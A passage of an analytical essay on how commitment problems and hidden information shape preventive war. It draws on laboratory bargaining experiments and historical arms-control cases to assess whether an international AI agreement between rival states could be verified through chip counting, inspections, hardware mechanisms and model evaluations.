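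Stafford and Trager also found that a deal does not always need inspectors. They extended the model in two ways, one in which the follower can research secretly and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries and share older ones on a fixed schedule. Deals survived in both extensions for some parameter values. Secret research is unattractive when the breakthrough is probably many periods away or when accidents are frequent or severe, because the deal already gives the follower useful technology and an accident could reveal the cheating. These results weaken the general rule that a longer detection lag makes agreements harder to keep, but they come from numerical calculations for particular cases, and each extension lets only one side hide its conduct.

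Another limit of the model for AI is that it gives both states the same chance of a discovery in each period they do research, however large the gap between them. If better AI systems speed up AI research, a follower that stays two discoveries behind may become less and less able to catch up. Its threat to race would weaken, and the leader might stop sharing, as it does in the model when the gap is too large.

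The follower also cannot attack or sabotage the leader's programme. It accepts that the leader will reach transformative AI first, in return for technology in the meantime, even though losing may be very harmful to it. A real follower might use the shared technology to prepare for preventive action as the breakthrough approached. In the model's final period, the leader keeps its last discovery, the race ends, and the follower can no longer protect itself by threatening to resume racing.

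## Laboratory experiments that separate the two obstacles

The models predict what rational players would do. It is hard to learn from real conflicts whether people behave that way, because the two obstacles usually occur together. Fearon, for example, used the summer of 1914 to illustrate both. Historians can find evidence of each, but they cannot observe what would have happened that summer if only one had been present.

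Hidden information is also hard to measure. Quek (2013) points out in *Rationalist Causes of War* that every international crisis involves some private information, and that researchers can never list all of it because it is private. They therefore have no crises without private information for comparison. The record of crises is also a skewed sample, because if leaders avoid a crisis by restraining themselves early, the commitment problem they solved never appears in the data.

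In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each player knows and whether promises are binding, then assigns players to conditions at random. If players in one condition fight much more often, the condition very probably caused the difference. The drawback is that the players are usually students competing for a few dollars.

### Binding and non-binding promises

Kai Quek ran his experiment for his doctoral thesis at MIT and published it in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), which also includes a study of Japan's decision to go to war in 1941. Seventy Harvard students took part in February 2011, in three sessions of about an hour. Each played a national leader bargaining with an anonymous opponent over a prize of 10 points, and opponents changed every round. The computer picked 9 of the 17 rounds for payment at 50 cents a point, and the students earned $19.87 on average.

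In the main game, Country A proposes a division of the prize, and Country B accepts it or fights. If B accepts, A becomes stronger and the game moves to a second stage, in which A states its final demand and B again accepts or fights. Each side loses 2 points if they fight. In the first stage the two are equally strong, so a war leaves each with 3 points. In the second stage, it leaves A with 5 and B with 1.

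In some rounds of Quek's experiment, the computer held A to its original proposal, and in others A could change it. Some players knew that both sides' cost of war was 2, while others knew only their own cost and were told that their opponent's was equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The second group therefore lacked information about their opponent's resolve, not its strength.

If A can change its proposal, theory predicts that B will always fight at once, because B can get 3 points now and A will later leave it little more than 1. If the proposal binds and costs are known, the two should never fight. If it binds and costs are hidden, there should be some risk of war. The students fought in the following shares of games:

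| | Costs of war known | Costs of war hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A's proposal binds | 17% | 23% |
| A can change its proposal | 63% | 55% |

Across both columns, players fought in 59% of games when A could change its proposal and in 20% when it could not. The difference was statistically significant whether or not costs were hidden (p < 0.0001 in each case). Hiding the costs barely changed the overall rate of war (39% against 40%).

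The students also fought for the reason proposed in the theory. When promises did not bind, 89% of wars broke out in the first stage, before the shift in power. If B accepted the first proposal, A went back on it 93% of the time. Each student played five rounds with binding promises and five without, and half of the students started with binding promises. The war rate rose from 22% to 67% in the first round after promises stopped binding, and fell from 63% to 25% in the first round after they began to bind. In the last three of the ten rounds, the rate was 6% with binding promises and 65% without.

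Binding promises did not prevent every war, partly because some players misjudged their offers. In the first three rounds, most failures followed an offer that left B exactly the 3 points it could get by fighting, so B lost nothing by refusing.

The experiment compares a severe commitment problem with none at all. In the condition without one, the computer held Country A to its word more firmly than any treaty can hold a government. The game also made it harder for A to reassure B than it is in Powell's model. The players divided the prize only once, at the end, so A had nothing to hand over in advance. A also made the final demand. Keeping 7 points and leaving B with 3 would have been better for A than fighting, but nothing stopped A from taking 8 or 9. The wars therefore depended on A's control over the final terms as well as on its growing strength. If A could have given B points in advance,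 or if B had had a say in the final division, the two might have fought less.

### Why hidden costs made so little difference

Theory predicted war whenever promises were not binding, whether or not costs were hidden, so hiding costs could increase the risk only when promises were binding. Even then, the design left little room for hidden costs to have an effect.

A player in A's position who has a cost of 2 and doesn't know B's cost does best on average by demanding 6 or 7 points. The player should expect a demand of 6 to fail 20% of the time, because an opponent with no cost of war would refuse it, and a demand of 7 to fail 40% of the time. But Quek gave every player a cost of 2 to keep costs the same in all conditions, so every opponent did at least as well by accepting either demand as by fighting. Although the players were uncertain about their opponents' costs, they never met the unusually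 resolved opponents who cause the wars in the models.

Even so, the results leaned slightly towards the theory. With binding promises, players with hidden costs fought an average of 1.23 wars in five rounds, compared with 0.83 for the others. The difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085), but it is compatible with a modest effect. Quek concluded only that the data gave no clear support for the prediction about this type of private information. He also noted that the effect should be weaker where the theory predicts only a risk of war than where it predicts certain war.

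The experiment did not test hidden strength, which Fey and Ramsay found harder to deal with than hidden resolve. It also had no version without a power shift, so it cannot show what hidden information does when neither side is growing stronger. Other work suggests that hidden information still matters in that case. Quek's review of bargaining experiments in economics found that talks generally break down more often when one side knows more than the other, although the models' detailed predictions do not always hold.

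The result suggests that two governments negotiating over AI would gain little from learning how much the other wants to avoid a conflict if one of them will soon be able to rewrite the deal. It provides much less evidence about inspection, because inspectors would try to establish how strong the leading side is and whether it is secretly growing stronger, and every player in Quek's game already knew both.

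The thesis also tested costly signals in online experiments with large samples of Americans. More resolved players were more likely to pay for a costly threat, as theory predicts, but the recipients did not necessarily respond as the senders expected, and both sides wasted resources as a result. These signals were threats rather than assurances, but a leader that made an expensive gesture of restraint could also fail to get the response it expected.

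### When the future matters more

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested another prediction of the commitment models, that the declining side is more likely to fight when the future matters more. This reverses the familiar result from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players who expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate because each can punish the other later.

Tingley recruited 72 students in 2009. In each period, Player A offered Player B a share of a resource worth $1. If B refused, a lottery decided who got the resource in that period and all later ones, and each player paid 20 cents. A's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 from the second period on. After each period, the computer continued the game with probability 0.3 for half the students and 0.7 for the others. This probability has the same effect as the discount factor *δ* in Powell's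 model. Both players knew all these numbers.

Fearon's original model implies that B will refuse every first offer if

*δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *δ*)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and *c*<sub>B</sub> is B's cost of fighting. When the probability of continuing is 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side about 0.02, so no offer can prevent a fight. When it is 0.3, the left side is negative, and A can keep the peace by offering about 73 cents.

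Each student played every other student in the session once, and then the whole exercise was repeated. These are the shares of first offers that B refused:

| First-period offers | Game continues with probability 0.3 | Game continues with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first run | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second run | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, second run | 35% | 61% |

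In the second run, the difference for all offers was only suggestive (p = 0.08, one-sided), but the difference for generous offers was clear (p < 0.01). The best evidence for the theory is that players who expected a long future often refused offers that others accepted.

Half of the first offers failed even when a peaceful deal was possible. One reason is that A offered too little. The average offer in the second run was 63 cents, 10 cents below what the theory required. The effect also became stronger after students had played 11 opponents. Governments don't get that kind of practice, although they have advisers who can work out the consequences. Tingley also had students of game theory play the game, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture refused somewhat more often, but the difference could have been due to chance.

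Quek pointed out that Tingley's experiment had no condition in which the commitment problem disappeared completely. Tingley's experiment therefore shows how the problem grows with the importance of the future, whereas Quek's shows what happens when the problem is removed. Using a different model, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) independently found in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* that their subjects, like Tingley's, became more likely to choose risky conflict as the future became more important.

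### Promises and payments that nobody enforces

Players in Quek's game almost always broke a promise when they could, but in other experiments many people kept promises that the rules did not enforce. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) had 198 students at a private American university each play the same partner for 30 periods. In each period the pair competed for a $1 prize. Both could spend money on the contest, which they did not get back, and each player's chance of winning was their share of the total spending.

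Before the contest, a coin flip could award the whole prize to one player, but either player could reject the result and fight. A player who accepted a loss got nothing, while fighting was worth 25 cents in theory, so a player interested only in money should always have fought after losing the flip. Kimbrough and colleagues compared a free, automatic flip with a free flip that both players had to agree to hold, and with one that required the same agreement and cost each player 5 cents.

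| Version of the coin flip | How often the pair used it | How often the loser accepted the result | How often the pair avoided conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic and free | Always | 58% | 54% |
| Optional and free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Optional and costly | 26% | 78% | 20% |

The fee made losers more likely to accept the result of the coin flip, perhaps because it discouraged players who did not intend to do so, and perhaps because each player saw that the other had paid to avoid a fight. But it also kept most pairs from using the coin, so pairs who faced the fee fought more often than pairs who could flip for free. Similarly, an AI treaty that was expensive to join might have unusually reliable members, but few of them.

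These pairs had advantages that a declining state would lack. The coin favoured each player about half the time, so a player who accepted a loss could hope that its partner would do the same later. Both players also remained equally able to fight. When power shifts, the same side does worse in every later round, and a decisive strategic advantage would end reciprocity. Quek prevented reciprocity by never matching the same two players twice in the same part of the experiment. This may help to explain why his players kept so few promises, but the two games differ in too many other ways to be sure.

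A coin flip is less useful when players are unequal in strength, even if both agree to it beforehand. *Resolving Conflict by a Random Device* found that such a flip prevented some conflicts between players of similar strength. Its model predicts that a much stronger player will prefer to fight, because a fair coin gives it only an even chance of the prize. A lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning a war, as Powell suggested, would remove that reason to fight, but the loser would still have to accept the result.

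Unenforced deals also helped somewhat in experiments on side payments. In *Make him an offer he can't refuse*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2010) let one player offer the other money to avoid a contest. When accepting the money meant giving up the contest, payments reduced conflict, although 30% of recipients turned them down. When the recipient could take the money and fight anyway, theory predicted that nobody would offer any. Payments still reduced wasteful spending on the contest, though by less than binding payments did, and about half of the reduction came from players who fought but spent less.

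A follow-up, *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, found that larger non-binding offers made conflict less likely, and that pairs were 44% more likely to avoid it when players had earned their roles instead of receiving them at random. But players whose offers failed to prevent a conflict spent more on fighting. If a leader's offer failed to keep a rival patient, the leader might likewise respond more harshly than if it had never made the offer.

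### From students to governments

Quek thought the tiny sums at stake might have led him to underestimate the commitment problem. A student whose opponent breaks a promise loses a few dollars, while a betrayed government may lose lives and territory, so it should be more wary of promises. That is plausible, but a government also has far more to lose by attacking. Fighting in Quek's game always destroyed 4 of the 10 points, so the results do not show what people would do if conflict were much more or much less destructive.

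Student players may also behave differently from officials. Quek replied that Fearon's predictions apply to any decision-maker, and Tingley expected people with experience of shifting power to reach the predicted behaviour sooner. Quek also told his players that they were national leaders at the brink of war, partly to reduce the concern for fairness that leads people in many bargaining games to split a prize equally. The story may have made them more willing to fight. All the players read it, so it cannot explain the difference between binding and non-binding promises, but it is a reason not to treat 63% as an estimate of how often real states would fight.

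Quek's and Tingley's experiments are least like the AI rivalry in that the computer told players exactly how large the coming shift in power would be and when it would happen. Governments can only guess how far an AI lead will grow, and that doubt may hold them back from attacking, as it does in the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a late stage of the rivalry, when both governments are confident that the leader is about to pull away, than about an early stage, when neither knows whether it will.

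## The historical record of inspected agreements and shifting power

Some historical cases separate hidden information from the inability to commit fairly well, though none does so as cleanly as Quek's experiment. Britain went to war in 1939 after learning what its opponent wanted, and Japan went to war in 1941 after calculating how fast it would weaken. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. Three arms agreements, one with Iran and two between Washington and Moscow, ended even though they provided for inspectors.

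### Japan in 1941

On 1 August 1941, an American oil embargo took effect against Japan, whose armed forces depended on imported oil. Quek compared Japanese leaders' arguments before and after the embargo, using nearly complete notes of their top-level meetings.

On 2 July, Japan's leaders had discussed the war in China and a possible attack on the Soviet Union. They accepted that their plans might lead to war with Britain and the United States, but the foreign minister urged caution and nobody presented a plan for attacking the Americans. The next conference, on 6 September, focused on Japan's declining position. The head of the planning board reported that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even under strict rationing. Briefing papers predicted that the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. The first three speakers argued that waiting would weaken Japan,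 and the conference set late October as the deadline for war preparations.

The officials who wrote the briefing papers also considered a deal, but they thought concessions would bring only "a temporary peace", because the United States, once stronger, was "sure to demand more and more concessions". The declining side in Powell's model reasons the same way. Japanese leaders had little faith in treaties in general. In July one of them had argued that nobody would call it treachery if Japan attacked the Soviet Union despite their neutrality pact.

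Inspectors could have done little about this fear, because Japan already had good figures for its own oil and a reasonable idea of what American shipyards were building. Japan's hidden resolve may still have contributed to the war. Dean Acheson, a senior American official who helped run the embargo, thought no rational Japanese leader could expect an attack to end in anything but disaster. The United States had also caused much of Japan's decline and could have reversed that part by selling oil again. The two governments negotiated for months over terms that would have required Japan to withdraw troops from China. Quek's study covers only Japanese reasoning, so it does not explain why those talks failed.

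The notes may give too much weight to military arguments because an army representative took them. Quek also assumes that the leaders stated their real reasons. He chose the case partly because the shift in power was so sudden and obvious. The case therefore shows that fear of decline can drive a decision for war, but not how often it does.

### Britain before the war of 1939

Britain's problem in the 1930s was at first a lack of information about Hitler's aims. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards but did not want to "rush to conclusions". Britain and France made a series of concessions, which Powell interprets as a way of finding out how much would satisfy Hitler. At Munich that September, they let Germany take the border regions of Czechoslovakia. Hitler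 had called these his last territorial demand in Europe, but he occupied Prague in March 1939.

Britain eventually learned what it would take to satisfy Hitler and refused to grant it, which the standard information models do not allow for. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he did not "see any way of accommodating him". Powell concludes that Britain and Germany would probably have fought even if neither had hidden anything.

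The commitment models offer one possible explanation for why Britain preferred war to the concessions Hitler wanted. Letting Germany expand in the east would have given it more land, industry and raw materials, and after it occupied Prague, Britain could not rely on its promise to stop there. Powell's argument requires only that Britain had this preference, whatever the reason.

Hitler was also uncertain about Britain. On 25 August 1939, he ordered an attack on Poland for the next day. He cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On 31 August he still expected Britain and France to stay out. Powell accepts that Hitler would probably not have pressed Poland that year if he had known that Britain would stand firm.

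Better information might have prevented the war that began in September 1939, but Powell thinks it would only have postponed it. In 1937 Hitler had told his senior commanders that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945, and that he would act by then at the latest. When he attacked Britain in the summer of 1940 because it refused to negotiate, he had little doubt left about its determination. Later events might have changed his plans, but his timetable suggests that he would not have delayed war beyond 1945.

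### Iraq before 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The chief inspector for chemical and biological weapons asked for several more months. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and the American-led team that later searched the country found no stockpiles of these weapons.

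Better information seems more likely to have prevented a war in this case than in any of the others, but Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, could not easily supply it. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. Because inspectors reported to the whole Security Council, they could not reassure the United States without also informing Iran. American intelligence agencies had also used the inspections of the 1990s to spy on Hussein's security services, so he had some reason to fear what inspectors might pass on, as Coe and Vaynman's model would predict.

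The inspectors in Iraq also had only about sixteen weeks, which mattered because a government that started out almost certain of a secret programme needed several clean rounds of inspection to be reassured. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a rival has a secret programme, and each round of inspection would find an existing programme 80% of the time. The government should still put the chance at about 64% after one clean round, 26% after two and 7% after three. Even 26% is just enough to make the follower in the running example attack. These figures assume that the rounds do not all miss the same thing for the same reason.

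The objection is that Washington feared what Iraq would become as well as what it was thought to have. An essay on Political Violence at a Glance describes the invasion as a preventive war to stop Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. President Bush argued in 2002 that waiting for threats to materialise fully would mean waiting too long, and Vice President Cheney warned that the return of inspectors might give false comfort. The team that found no stockpiles also concluded that Hussein had wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so complete information would have revealed that ambition as well as the absence of weapons.

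That might still have led to war, depending on how long inspections could have lasted. The United Nations planned to keep monitoring Iraq after lifting sanctions, and a new weapons programme would have taken years, leaving time to respond. But inspections had already collapsed once, and several members of the Security Council were losing interest in enforcement. Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a state attacks on suspicion, fits this mixture of hidden information and inability to commit better than either obstacle alone. Neither obstacle explains much if American leaders wanted to remove Hussein whatever weapons he had, as some critics of the war believe.

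### Iran and the limits that expired

Inspectors gave a much clearer answer in Iran, where the agreement of 2015 exchanged limits on uranium enrichment for relief from sanctions. Its terms differ from those of the two agreements between Washington and Moscow in ways that help to explain how each ended:

| | Iran nuclear agreement | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Enrichment to 3.67% and a stock of 300 kg | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side |
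| Intended duration | 10 to 15 years for the main limits | Unlimited | 10 years, which the two sides extended by 5 |
| On-site inspection | Throughout the American membership | Until 2001 | Until 2020 |
| Main complaint before the end | Limits too short and too narrow | A Russian missile that the United States said was banned | Russia's suspension of its participation in 2023 |
| End | The United States left in May 2018 | The United States left in August 2019 | Expired in February 2026 |

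American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, and the Trump administration certified Iranian compliance twice in 2017 but left the agreement the following year. President Trump objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and that its limits would expire.

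The last objection describes a commitment problem that inspectors could not solve. The limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were due to ease after ten years, and the caps on enrichment level and stockpile to end after fifteen. President Obama, who negotiated the deal, acknowledged in 2015 that by about the thirteenth year Iran might be able to produce enough material for a bomb almost at once. Iran could have reached that point without breaking any rule. Supporters of the deal replied that some inspection measures would last longer, that Iran's promise never to build a weapon had no end date, and that a decade was enough time to negotiate a successor.

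The election of a president who had campaigned against the Iran deal explains the timing of the US withdrawal better than the coming expiry of the deal's limits. In models with a delayed jump in power, the declining side acts shortly before the jump, but the United States left more than seven years before the limits on centrifuges were due to ease. The case also reverses the usual roles, because the stronger state broke its commitment. Iran had already sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and dismantled thousands of centrifuges, while the United States could restore sanctions quickly.

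Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By June 2025, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*, it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, while a weapon requires 90%. The 2015 deal had capped enrichment at 3.67%, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities for twelve days that month, and the United States joined in. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, according to *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The essay on Political Violence at a Glance had earlier described a hypothetical American war against an Iranian bomb as preventive.

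The attacks damaged Iran's programme and left outsiders knowing much less about it. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that month that he could not rule out the diversion of material to other uses, according to Iranian state media (Mehr News Agency, *غروسي يتخذ موقفًا ضد إيران من جديد*). The board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, according to Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (2026), published by a strongly pro-Israel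 outlet.

Iran has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and recently admitted inspectors to its power plant at Bushehr, but it refuses to discuss the other sites while the United States threatens further attacks, Outlook India reports. Iran may be hiding secret work, but a government with no secret work would also have reason to refuse, because a full account of where its uranium is would tell an attacker what to bomb. As in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a promise not to attack may have to come before disclosure. Negotiators of the 2015 deal started with good information about Iran's existing nuclear program and argued about its future, whereas negotiators in late 2026 lack clear information about either.

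### The INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991. The treaty's inspections ended ten years later, although its ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile beyond the permitted range. Russia denied it and later said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. It also accused the United States of breaching the treaty, including with missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could also fire cruise missiles.

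Much of this was an information problem. The two governments disagreed about how far a particular missile could fly, and no inspectors were left to examine it. Russia displayed the missile in January 2019, but the United States did not attend, arguing that a static display could not establish the missile's range. American intelligence had tracked the test flights, but publishing everything it knew would have shown Russia how it had tracked them. Continued inspections might have narrowed the dispute, though only monitoring flight tests could have settled it.

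Punishment was also slow. The United States withdrew five years after publicly accusing Russia, and said Russia had deployed the missile in the meantime. Such a delay can make a breach worthwhile even if the other side detects it.

China's growing strength gave the United States another reason to leave. China had never joined the treaty, and in 2017 the admiral who commanded American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would have violated it. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a type of ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty had banned. Inspectors could have resolved the dispute about the Russian missile, but they could not have changed what China was building, so it is uncertain whether Russian compliance would have kept the United States in the treaty.

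### START and the value of parity

The treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted longer. The START treaty of 1991 and its successor New START, which took effect in 2011, set equal limits for the two largest nuclear powers. The two countries exchanged data on their forces, and inspectors visited bases to check it, more than 300 times under New START.

The inspectors had a relatively easy job because neither side expected to gain a decisive lead. Each could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, so a few dozen hidden warheads would have changed little. Neither government had much reason to worry about what the other would do once it was much stronger, which is the main worry of a declining side.

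Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the numerical limits. American officials reported no significant Russian activity above those limits that year. The limits therefore appear to have outlasted the inspections by several years, which suggests that parity between the two arsenals helped keep both sides within them. Satellites also helped, since both sides could still see missile silos and bombers from space.

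New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the limit on warheads for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Vietnamese news report *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (VietNamNet). *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains that the United States was not interested because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China expanded its own. A Russian diplomat claimed in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) that Washington wanted to be free to use its capacity for a rapid build-up. The two explanations are compatible, although Russia has an interest in blaming the United States.

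In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) described February reports of an informal understanding between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, according to Kommersant, the two countries had no formal limits, informal understandings or negotiations. The United States now insists on Chinese participation, while Russia wants any future talks to take account of British and French weapons, VietNamNet reports. In *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article in Russian state media, Blinova (2026) reported that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks; the leaders' agreement does not limit any weapons.

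New START thus also lapsed because of a power shift, but one involving a state outside the treaty. Parity reassured the two parties only while no third state was catching up. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same difficulty if another country, or a company based in one, came close to the frontier.

### Statistical tests of shifting power

A few famous cases cannot show whether expected power shifts generally make war more likely. Statistical studies can compare thousands of pairs of states, but the theory is about what leaders expected, and most data sets record only how strong states turned out to be.

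*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) builds a statistical model that forecasts states' power, and uses it to estimate each state's expected future probability of winning a war against another. When that probability rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it. This is the most direct statistical support for the theory that shifting power leads to preventive war, since it links the attack to the target's expected gain. But the forecasts come from a model, and leaders at the time may have expected something different.

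A simpler exercise gives a less impressive result. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online teaching text, uses data on pairs of states from 1816 to 2010, keeping only neighbours and pairs that include a major power. It measures each state's strength by its share of the world's population, industry and military resources. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two states in one year, and *a*′ and *b*′ their strengths in the next, the shift in power is 1 − *k*, where

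*k* = (*a* × *b*′) / (*a*′ × *b*),

or the inverse of that fraction if it exceeds 1. For example, if one state's share grows from 0.10 to 0.11 while the other's stays at 0.10, *k* is about 0.91 and the shift about 0.09. The average shift in the data is 0.08 and the median 0.05.

Disputes involving threats or force were more likely in years just before a larger shift in power. The relationship was statistically significant but so weak that the chapter calls its practical importance negligible. The theory may predict this weakness. If two states are equally strong, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined strength, a median shift would raise one state's chance from 0.50 to about 0.51. In the running example, Powell's condition requires a jump of more than 0.11, even when both sides are very patient. By that condition, most years in the data contain no shift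 large enough to cause a preventive war.

The measure also has weaknesses that could bias the result in either direction. It leaves out nuclear weapons, which cause some of the fastest shifts in power. It assumes leaders could foresee next year's figures, and it ignores which side was gaining. A war that begins this year may also itself cause the change in strength recorded by next year.

Large shifts in power are hard to study because they seldom occur. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, consider large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". In the model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous. The study's historical evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, concerns a different result of the model, that war is more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debts.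 That result fits Powell's remark that borrowing can help a rising state compensate a declining one early. But the evidence does not test whether unlikely and extreme shifts, which an AI breakthrough might resemble, are the most dangerous.

### What the record leaves out

Historians know German, Japanese and Iraqi deliberations unusually well because those regimes fell in war and their secret papers became available. They know much less about governments that feared decline and accepted it. A collection of famous wars therefore makes both obstacles seem more likely to lead to war than they are.

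The record of treaties is biased in the opposite direction, because governments mostly sign agreements they expect to keep, and those with a strong reason to cheat often refuse to join. The START limits may have lasted more because of the kind of rivalry that produces such a treaty than because of the treaty itself. Inspectors also work mainly in countries that agreed to admit them or were forced to after a defeat, so their record provides little evidence about a rising power that can refuse.

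Each case can be read in more than one way. A historian who stressed Hitler's doubts about Britain could treat 1939 as an information problem, while one who stressed Hussein's ambitions could treat Iraq as a commitment problem. The firmest comparison is between the Iran nuclear deal and New START. In both, at least one side had good evidence of what the other was doing. Expected growth in a rival's power undermined confidence in the Iran deal from the beginning, but became decisive for New START only when China's arsenal began to grow quickly.

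### How far nuclear cases carry over to AI

Japan's planners could estimate the month in which their fuel would run out, and inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. AI has no comparable stock or threshold. Nobody knows how much more computing or research would produce a military breakthrough, so neither side can calculate a deadline. This uncertainty may make preventive war less likely, as it does in the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*.

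Doubt seems to have had the opposite effect in Iraq, but there it concerned weapons that one side might already be hiding. An AI race could involve both kinds of doubt, and inspection helps mainly with hidden programmes.

Another important difference is which side is rising. In the cases of Iraq and Iran, a very strong state attacked a much weaker one that it feared would rise. In AI, the rising side may already be the leader, so a follower that wanted to stop it would have to attack a stronger state. Japan's position in 1941 is closer to this, although a follower facing a nuclear-armed leader would be more likely to try sabotage than open attack.

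Japan's case also shows a risk in the measures a leader takes to stay ahead. The oil embargo was meant to restrain Japan, but it gave Japanese leaders a deadline to act before their oil ran out. American restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China similarly weaken a rival's future position. They create less pressure to act quickly, however, because China can keep using the chips it has and make more of its own, whereas Japan was burning oil that it could not replace.

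Preventive action against AI might also achieve less than an attack on a nuclear programme. Bombs can bury centrifuges, but destroying a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere or the methods its developers had learned. The attacker would delay its rival but would probably know less afterwards about what the rival still had, as happened when the bombing of Iran left the whereabouts of its enriched uranium uncertain.

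## What can be checked and what has been promised about AI in 2025 and 2026

Inspectors of an AI agreement would have four main ways to learn what a rival was doing. They could count its chips and data centres, visit the sites, read the data its chips record, or test its finished models. Each method provides different information, and some are much closer to being ready for use than others.

| Method | What it would establish | Readiness in 2026 | Main gap |
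|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | How much computing power a state has, and where | Feasible now for new chips and large sites | Smuggled, stockpiled and military chips |
| On-site inspection | What a building contains, and whether its chips are running | Needs permission more than new technology | Undeclared sites and copied models |
| Hardware mechanisms | Where a chip is and what kind of work it does | Prototypes | Tampering by a state |
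| Model evaluations | What a particular system can do | Already in use | Systems that a developer does not show, and disputes over scoring |

### Counting chips and data centres

A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and lithography machines those factories need. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) therefore argues that new chips are much easier to track than chips already sold. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Most existing AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and satellite images, electricity supplies and sales records can help outsiders check whether chips have gone elsewhere.

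The rest are harder to find. Smuggled chips leave no formal records. A government that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to declare those in military data centres. The important figure is the absolute number of chips that inspectors miss. If a country had 5 million chips and inspectors accounted for 98% of them, 100,000 would still be missing. By Barnett's figures, a developer may need between 10,000 and 100,000 chips to train a frontier model.

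A chip count also becomes less reassuring as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slower rate, and about 28 at the faster one. With a range that wide, nobody can say how long a given count would remain good enough.

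Developers might also split one training run across many small sites, and frontier companies still publish research on how to do this. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent state might disguise that traffic.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors on site could confirm the number of chips and check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. As a last resort, they could verify that the chips were switched off or disconnected. This is simple to check, but shutting the chips down would end the useful work that existing models do on them.

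Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify many significant agreements without speculative technical advances, although some would take a year or two of preparation. Getting states to allow inspections is the larger obstacle. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals who distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections, but thinks leaders are unlikely to accept them for AI today. Military sites are especially difficult because even a government with no secret AI programme would have to prove that it had none, and visits could expose military secrets.

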